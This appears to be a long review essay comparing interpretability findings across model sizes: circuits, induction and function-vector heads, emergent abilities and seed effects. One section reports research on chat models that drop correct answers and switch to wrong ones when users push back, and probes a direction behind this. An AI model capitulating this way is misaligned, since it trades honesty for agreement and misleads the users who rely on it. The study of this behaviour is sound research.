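The indirect object identification circuit is the most complicated one that researchers have compared across model sizes. It identifies which name occurs twice and then outputs the other one, in three stages. For example, it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

In the first stage, a duplicate-token head at the second "John" attends to the first "John" and records that the name has already occurred. Induction heads can provide the same signal indirectly, using information stored at "went" that the previous word was "John".

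Next, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) move this signal to the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. They change the queries of the name-mover heads in later layers so that these heads attend less to "John".

Finally, the name-mover heads attend from "to" back to the names. Because "John" is inhibited, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads also act at this point, lowering the probability of words that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they suppress the correct name, which does some harm, while in Pythia they mostly suppress the repeated name, which helps.

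To compare models, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach the prediction only through chosen later heads. For each stage they computed a ratio:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the known head types}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that act on this stage}}$$

For the S-inhibition heads, for example, the denominator covers every head that affects the name-movers. Tigges and colleagues identified the circuit in Pythia-160M, then calculated the three ratios at many checkpoints for each model from 160M to 2.8B. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They changed little once the circuit had formed. Name-mover, copy suppression and S-inhibition heads were part of the circuit at every size. The main difference was that only the models larger than Pythia-160M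 had duplicate-token heads in their circuits.

This is good evidence that the main mechanism is the same in small and large models, but a ratio just above 50% means that heads that fit none of the known types account for nearly half of the effect. A larger model could perform part of the task in a new way without changing these numbers much.

Pythia-70M is not part of this comparison because it never learned the task. Its depth does not obviously explain why. The longer route needs a previous-token head, an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name-mover head in successively later layers, which requires at least four layers, and Pythia-70M has six. The model may be too narrow or have too few heads, or training may have failed to produce the circuit.

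### The same jobs, but different heads

The heads in these circuits can change function during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model continued to perform the task. Near the end of training, the main successor head in layer 5 lost its function while a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The ratios for the name circuit stayed level through changes like these, so the algorithm seems to persist even when the heads that carry it out change.

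Tigges and colleagues compared the heads and MLPs in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints. They found more overlap and fewer abrupt changes in the larger models than in the 70M and 160M ones, though the pronoun circuit still sometimes changed substantially late in training.

Chance can also affect which layers a circuit forms in. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model of 51 million parameters six times with different random seeds. The training text was simple stories, some with a planted "secret code" that the model later had to recall. All six runs learned to do this. In one run, the heads that mattered were all in the first of the eight layers. In the other five, Xu's method picked out heads in the last three layers, though in at least one of these the first-layer heads mattered as well. Since the layers can vary this much between models of the same size, a difference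 between a small and a large model may have nothing to do with size.

### Do circuits grow with the model?

Even if large models use the same algorithms as small ones, they might use more components to run them. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLPs in each Pythia model's circuits over training and correlated this average with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. The researchers attribute the growth to larger models dividing a function among more heads of the same kind.

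However, Pythia has only six sizes from 70M to 2.8B. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. All four correlations are positive, which is some evidence of growth, but that evidence is weaker than it looks from the size of the correlations alone.

Xu found no such growth for induction heads. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right token at least 50 times the attention that token would get if the head attended equally to every token in the text. With 256 tokens, this is about a fifth of the head's attention. Xu then ablated all the heads that met this threshold to check that the model needed them for induction. OLMo and OLMoE are two other open model families, and OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. The last column follows from the two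 before it.

| Model | Total heads | Induction heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 144 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1B active | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that a small circuit of 3 to 11 heads does induction at all these sizes, and that the circuit doesn't grow in proportion to the total number of heads. But in this table the total doesn't rise with parameter count, and the share of induction heads is similar in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

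The count also depends on the threshold. In Pythia-1B, 3 heads pass at 50 times the equal share, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. Ablating the 3 heads cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and ablating all 11 brought it to zero. The starting accuracy is very low because the test uses random tokens and a single repetition. Accuracy is also unstable. When Xu ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in the same numbers as the 11, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36% across draws. The count of 3 is therefore uncertain for this model.

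The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues count every head and MLP needed to keep 80% of a model's performance on a task, including heads with weak or overlapping roles, while Xu counts only sharply focused heads of one type. A larger model could add many components with minor roles, which would raise the first count and leave the second unchanged.

A third measure uses units smaller than attention heads. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons and single channels of the attention heads and the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

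For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a set level. The circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

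Another task depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. The circuit copies the variable's name to the position where the code creates the set, and later uses the name to find that position again. An induction head works in much the same way.

On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The number of parts in a circuit therefore depends heavily on how widely training has spread a computation, as well as on how complicated the computation is. When Gao and colleagues made the sparse models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the circuits became smaller and the models predicted better. They haven't been able to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so it's unclear whether this continues in large models.

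### Other model families and harder tasks

Tigges and colleagues studied only Pythia, and they say they can't tell whether their results depend on its architecture and training. Work on other model families suggests that some of the results do.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, at sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted how many attention heads had to be removed before each model lost 80% of its performance. On the name task, the Pythia models needed 5, 2 and 3 removals, in order of size, and each Qwen model needed only one. On induction, the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28, while the Qwen models needed 2, 6 and 6. The difference between the two families was far larger than any trend with size.

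Venkatesh attributes this to grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. In the Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set, so removing one set can disable all of them. Part of the contrast may therefore arise because a single removal can disable more heads in these models. The families also differ in their training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that settling the cause would require comparing matched models with and without shared keys and values.

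Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although Xu cut that model's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05% by removing two heads. Venkatesh measured loss, on which Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing, while Xu measured how often the model ranked the right token first. A model can be right one time in twenty and still have a high average loss if it assigns high probability to wrong tokens the rest of the time.

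The disagreement over the name task is even stranger. A companion paper by Xu, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), reports that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters prefers the right name only 57% of the time. In that study, the smallest models to solve the task reliably had about 1 billion active parameters. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small, in line with earlier results. The 124M model in Xu's first paper has the same shape as GPT-2 small but was trained on different text, and the companion paper probably uses the same model. If so, two models of the same size and shape differ by more than 20 percentage points, and the observed threshold for this task depends heavily on training.

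Xu also reports that the attention patterns that matter most for the name task differ among Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. These models have similar numbers of active parameters, so the differences don't show that size changes the circuit. The circuits may therefore agree across Pythia models partly because those models share a training recipe.

The choice of tasks may matter more than the choice of models. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because small models could do them, which excludes tasks that only large models can do. One of the tasks, finding the name that occurs only once, may also have few sensible solutions. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends.

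## The view that larger models solve the same task with different circuits

Tigges and colleagues found the same types of attention head at every model size, but Yin and Steinhardt found that the relative importance of two types in few-shot tasks changed with size. They studied 45 such tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. Induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, but few-shot accuracy in the large models depended mostly on function vector heads.

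### Scoring the two kinds of head

If a few-shot prompt demonstrates translation into French and ends with "fish", an induction head can't copy the right answer, "poisson", because that word is not in the prompt. A function vector head can still help because it encodes the task, which later layers can apply to "fish".

To compute induction scores, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

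The function vector score measures what a head's output does. Yin and Steinhardt first averaged the output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "dog" might come with the French for "house", and replaced the head's output with the stored average:

$$\text{FV score} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled, head replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

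A high score means that the head alone restores some of the information that the shuffling destroyed. The function vector for the task is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers, most models recovered most of their normal accuracy on shuffled prompts.

They used 26 of the tasks to score the heads and the other 19 to test what happens when the heads are missing.

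### Ablation with exclusion

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% by both induction score and function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score can therefore remove many function vector heads too, which makes the induction heads look more important than they are.

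To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed heads in order of induction score, they skipped any in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average, then compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced it, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size.

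In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads. They didn't exclude heads that also carry function vectors, so some of that loss may come from those heads.

### Why earlier work credited induction heads

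Most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because they used the loss score instead of few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss score, they also found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models with a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same split between the two measures. It also tracked the harm at each position in a text. The harm from removing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. This helps explain the split, because the loss score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th, and an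 ablation that raises both by the same amount doesn't change it.

### Heads that change from one kind to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many of the heads that became function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector heads became induction heads.

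Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider the possibility that function vector heads combine induction with something else, which would lower their induction scores by dividing their attention among several functions. Against this, they point out that few-shot accuracy still drops sharply when they remove only function vector heads with low induction scores. But "low" here means outside the top 2%, so it includes a head at the 95th percentile, which may still do a good deal of induction.

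*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that seem to do both. In its prompts, every sum is one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3, and the model must apply the same rule to a new sum. The circuit has the layout of an induction circuit, but its heads write the function "add one" where an induction head would write a token. Each head supplies a different piece of the function. The study found signs of this mechanism in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the two kinds of head may be less distinct than they appear from the scores.

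These changes happened in a similar order and at similar times in Pythia models of every size, which fits what Tigges and colleagues found. But the finished models differ by size in how much they depend on each kind of head.

### A new circuit or a different balance

Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in function vector scores with model size, though we would expect larger models to score higher if they had acquired a new mechanism. Induction scores were also similar across models. Pythia-70M had very low function vector scores, but so did Llama 2, the largest model they tested. Most of the smaller models already had both induction heads and function vector heads, so the results look more like a change in the balance between them than a new circuit.

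The comparison with Pythia-70M is also fragile. That model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Its scores are low too, so its "function vector heads" may barely qualify as such.

Removing a group of heads can have little effect even when individual heads matter, because their effects can cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Among the heads that responded to the labels, "writers" supported the right answer and "cancellers" worked against it. On one family of rules in Pythia-410M, removing the writers reduced the right label's lead by 0.25 nats of log-probability, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy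 by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Wang did not test whether induction heads split in the same way. If they do, removing them all could look harmless even though some of them matter.

Some more direct evidence suggests that larger models have an extra way to do a task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. The larger model may have another way of doing the task, or it may have weak induction heads that the researchers' cut-off missed.

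Venkatesh reports a change in where Qwen2.5 models recall facts as they get larger. Removing every attention head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, but by 97% and 93% in the 1.5B and 7B models. Venkatesh interprets this as a sudden reorganisation of the circuit. However, the most important head for the name task also moved to the first layer between 0.5B and 1.5B. A head that matters for both recalling capitals and keeping track of names may do general processing that all the later layers need.

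*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for separate circuits within the same model for different versions of the same task, such as the name task. A circuit found on one version worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested, which is much less agreement than Bayat Makou and colleagues found on their copying task. If one model can use several mechanisms for what researchers call a single task, a small and a large model may seem to use different circuits only because the test prompts happened to trigger different mechanisms.

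### Following flipped labels

Behavioural tests had already suggested that larger models learn from examples differently. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive film reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. It graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", small models lost more accuracy than large ones.

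Even in this study, size was not the only factor. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models, but never below chance for the versions further trained to follow instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) then showed that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels can restore the ability to follow flipped labels. After this training, models of every size tested followed them much better than the instruction-tuned versions did.

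Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that none could override the usual meaning of a label. But the main measure, the "override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero for any model.

Given eight film reviews with flipped labels, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 37.4% against the original labels, so it followed the flipped labels more than 60% of the time. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 66.9% at 1 billion parameters, 81.6% at 4 billion and 63.0% at 12 billion, so accuracy did not change steadily with size. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per label, which may be part of the reason they saw a clearer trend.

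None of these studies looked at circuits. A model could follow flipped labels because it has a better mechanism for learning from examples, or because it relies less on what the labels normally mean.

### A direction for giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked inside the models to study a behaviour that occurs at every size they tested. A chat model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model either keeps its answer or switches to a wrong one. They tested eight models on a pool of 568 questions, using four types of objection.

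For some questions, the model gave in to some objections and held firm against others. For these questions, the residual stream was recorded at the last token before the model's reply. Subtracting the average vector for holding firm from the average vector for giving in gives a direction in the residual stream. If this direction captures a real difference between the two outcomes, new cases of giving in should lie further along it than new cases of holding firm.

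They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before collecting any data, they set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction.

| Model | AUROC | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | no |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | no |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.617 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | yes |
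| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | yes |

Both families cross the threshold somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the Qwen scores jump while the Llama scores rise gradually. The gradual rise may partly reflect the Llama models' shared origin, since Meta made the two small ones by pruning the 8B model and training them to match the outputs of larger ones.

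A direction can predict a model's behaviour without helping to cause it. When Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from every layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Removing the corresponding direction had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, or in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the direction had failed the test. They did not run this experiment on the 14B model. The causal evidence therefore comes only from Qwen2.5 7B, where nearly three quarters of the behaviour remained after the direction was removed.

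The scores are also uncertain. Each direction comes from only 17 to 84 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B passed by just 0.01. The cases compared for each question always involved different types of objection, so the direction may partly reflect the wording.

All the models except the smallest Qwen scored higher than they did with shuffled outcomes, so most of the small models had a weak version of the signal. The behaviour changed smoothly too. The smallest Qwen model abandoned right answers at 5 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, and this ratio fell steadily to 0.7 in the largest. A signal that gets stronger with size would explain these results about as well as a new mechanism.

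### Separating size from depth and training

Extra layers alone can't explain the change in the Qwen results, because the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model only 28. But the models also differ in width and number of heads, and Aamir and Bin Adil can't separate the effects of these from the effect of parameter count.

The few-shot results have the same problem, because depth, width and parameter count mostly rise together in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied. Pythia-1B is a useful exception. It has fewer layers than Pythia-410M, but each of its heads has 256 dimensions, compared with 64 in Pythia-410M and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Yin and Steinhardt found unusually high function vector scores in the 1B and 1.4B models and suggest that large heads may be the reason.

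Wang's results follow the same order. In Pythia-1B, removing writers and cancellers together reduced the correct label's lead by 0.43 nats on one family of rules and 0.78 on the other. The reductions were 0.13 and 0.38 in Pythia-1.4B, and 0.00 and 0.14 in Pythia-410M. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but among them the effect clearly doesn't rise steadily with parameter count.

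Training matters even when the finished models have the same shape. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One had 36 layers from the start. Another started with four and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of its own layers, which were then trained separately. The third had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice. Few-shot performance depended most on function vector heads in all three, but removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced performance more in the second and third models than in the first.

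The copying seems to have spread early induction heads through the grown model. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. The grown model ended with the same size and depth as the ordinary one, so its greater reliance on induction heads must come from how it was trained.

However, a model with more active induction heads doesn't necessarily rely on them more. Sabry and Belz mixed short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text while keeping total computation the same. The induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Removing the top induction heads did the most relative harm in the models trained only on natural text.

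Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show that a model's mechanism can change while its size stays fixed. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, and varied the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them and never formed an induction head, but with more it formed an induction head, which works on any chain.

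With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, however, further training eventually replaced the induction head with a second circuit. This circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second MLP then retrieves that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from one sequence into another, the model made predictions as if the second sequence came from the first sequence's chain.

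Size affects how many chains this second circuit can store. In a simplified version of the circuit, the limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a point, and removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the limit tenfold. A larger language model might likewise recognise and recall many tasks for which a smaller one has to rely on induction. That would produce the trend Yin and Steinhardt found, even if both kinds of circuit are available at every size. So far, the evidence for this explanation comes only from toy models.

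## Sudden jumps with size: fixed thresholds, scoring effects or chance

Most studies of size train one model per size and treat it as typical. This is risky when an ability seems to appear suddenly, with the small models in a family failing at a task and the large ones succeeding. The larger models may have formed a circuit that the smaller ones can't, but the jump could also come from how researchers score the answers or from luck in a handful of training runs.

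### A real change past some scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of cases. Typically, models do no better than random guessing across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the next model up does far better. On a test of three-digit sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

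Wei and colleagues offer only intuitions about the cause. They suggest that a problem with several sequential steps may need a matching number of layers, and that a test of knowledge may need enough parameters to hold the facts. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) makes a stronger case for depth with a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Such a minimum is a real threshold because it doesn't depend on how the answers are scored.

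Even so, Wei and colleagues don't claim that an ability needs one particular size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smallest model to do clearly better than guessing had 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family, 280 billion in DeepMind's Gopher family and 70 billion in its Chinchilla family, though the Gopher and Chinchilla figures cover only some of the subjects. Chinchilla used about as much training computation as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A minimum size reported from such a study is therefore only the threshold observed in the models tested.

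The threshold may be in training loss rather than size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same training loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On four of the tests (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. A smaller model could also pass this threshold if training on more text lowered its loss enough. The figure of 2.2 may not hold for other model families, because loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer.

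### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A common score called exact match gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of *n* tokens

$$\text{exact match} = p^{\,n}$$

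The formula reproduces the shape of the published curves, although errors are not independent. In an imaginary family of six models, the loss per token halves from each model to the next. The probability of the right token is *e* to the power of minus the loss.

| Model | Loss per token | Probability of the right token | Wrong tokens in a 5-token answer | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
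|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| B | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| C | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% | 1.8% |
| D | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% | 14% |
| E | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| F | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from each model to the next, and no model stands out. Exact match on five-token answers stays below 2% for the first two models and reaches 37% at the fourth. Doubling the answer length delays this rise by one model. A researcher who counts 10% as success would therefore put the threshold at model C for five-token answers and at model D for ten-token answers.

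A small test set makes the jump look sharper. Model A gets about one short answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer had to match exactly to count as correct, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly with model size. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

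The usual score for multiple-choice questions is also all-or-nothing, because the right option has to get the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, this score and exact match account for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, though that share could just reflect how many tasks use those two scores. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which is stronger evidence for a scoring effect. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal values of 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

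However, a model's Brier score can improve even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model can only guess on questions with four options each. If it puts all its probability on a random option, it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75. It has the same chance of being right in both cases, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would show only that it had become less overconfident.

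Du and colleagues report that, on the two exams, the Brier score was already improving before the loss reached the threshold, but the probability of the right option stayed flat until then. That probability is also a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why it stayed flat. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists more tasks where performance jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a jump under their cut-off.

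Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They accept that scoring can hide gradual progress but call this an incomplete explanation because it doesn't predict the size at which scores will start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages but don't rule out real ones.

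Because of the scoring problem, a model below a reported minimum size may already have much of the relevant circuit. Model B gets 45% of tokens right, but a researcher who saw only its exact-match score of 1.8% might not think its internals worth studying.

### Successes and failures at the same size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both accounts. They propose that at a given size, some training runs learn a skill and others don't, depending on the random seed, and that increasing the size changes the probability of learning it. On this account, the jump is real for any one model, which either has the skill or lacks it, but the size at which the jump appears is partly due to chance.

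Testing this takes many runs, so Zhao and colleagues used small transformers and a simple skill, adding long numbers. They trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, to see whether the models had learned a method that works on longer numbers than they had seen. To make this feasible, they had the models write each answer backwards and added markers to help line up the digits. One set of models had 6 layers and 1 to 12 heads per layer, and the other had 8 heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers. Every head was the same size, so models with more heads were also wider. Zhao and colleagues trained each size 200 times with different seeds.

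At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. At 3 layers, or at 2 heads per layer, some runs suddenly did very well, while others of the same size remained in a separate, low-scoring group. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common result stayed low over a wider range of sizes and then jumped.

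Zhao and colleagues interpret the first successes as a sign of a minimum capacity. The exact depth is a little uncertain, since an appendix also lists the two-layer models among the most clearly divided. Their evidence that one layer is too few at any width comes from a different task, counting from one number to another. After training on sequences of up to 30 numbers, one-layer models of every width tested were nearly perfect at that length, but all of them failed on sequences of 60.

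This account still includes a fixed minimum size, but a lower one than a study with one run per size would usually find. For a range of sizes above that minimum, the result depends on the random seed.

### How one set of odds gives a jump or a straight line

Suppose a model family has five sizes. Runs that fail to learn a given skill score 2% at any size, while runs that learn it score higher in larger models. Two laboratories each train one model per size.

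| Size | Runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Average over many runs | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 19% | 2% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 37% | 2% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory 1 would report a sudden jump between the third and fourth sizes, and laboratory 2 would report a straight line, even though both drew from the same odds. With these numbers, about 55% of such studies would find a single jump from failure to success, at a size that varies from study to study. Only about 4% would find the straight line. Nearly all the rest, about 41%, would find a larger model failing after a smaller one had succeeded, which might look like a puzzling effect of size.

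Something similar happened in the counting experiment. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the runs by seed, seed 93 gave a sharp jump and seed 205 an almost straight line. A seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so this amounts to picking one run per size at random. In the four-layer models, average accuracy fell and then rose as the width grew. The successful runs improved steadily throughout, so the dip came entirely from a change in the share of runs that succeeded.

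Zhao and colleagues also tested whether exact-match scoring had produced the two groups. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over the test. Because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, this measure tracks exact match, but it varies continuously. The addition runs still fell into two groups on this measure, whereas if scoring alone were responsible, they should have formed one group that shifted gradually with size.

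Models of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different solutions, and making them larger doesn't always bring them into agreement. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. On "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives correct English. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on such sentences, without applying either rule consistently. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the first rule.

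### The same test in language models

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset only the last attention layer and the output head, the matrix that scores output tokens, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values in the reset parts.

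When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B models split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because these models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5B models scored around 25% or higher. A larger share of exam questions had much the same effect as more parameters. At 5%, most of the 0.5B models scored near zero, and above 20%, they all scored around 25% or higher.

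The runs still fell into separate groups when scored with a continuous measure, the loss on the exam answers. A statistical test found that a single group would produce such a clear split less than 1 time in 1,000. The losses on the training text formed one smooth hump, so the runs split into groups on the exam but not in general.

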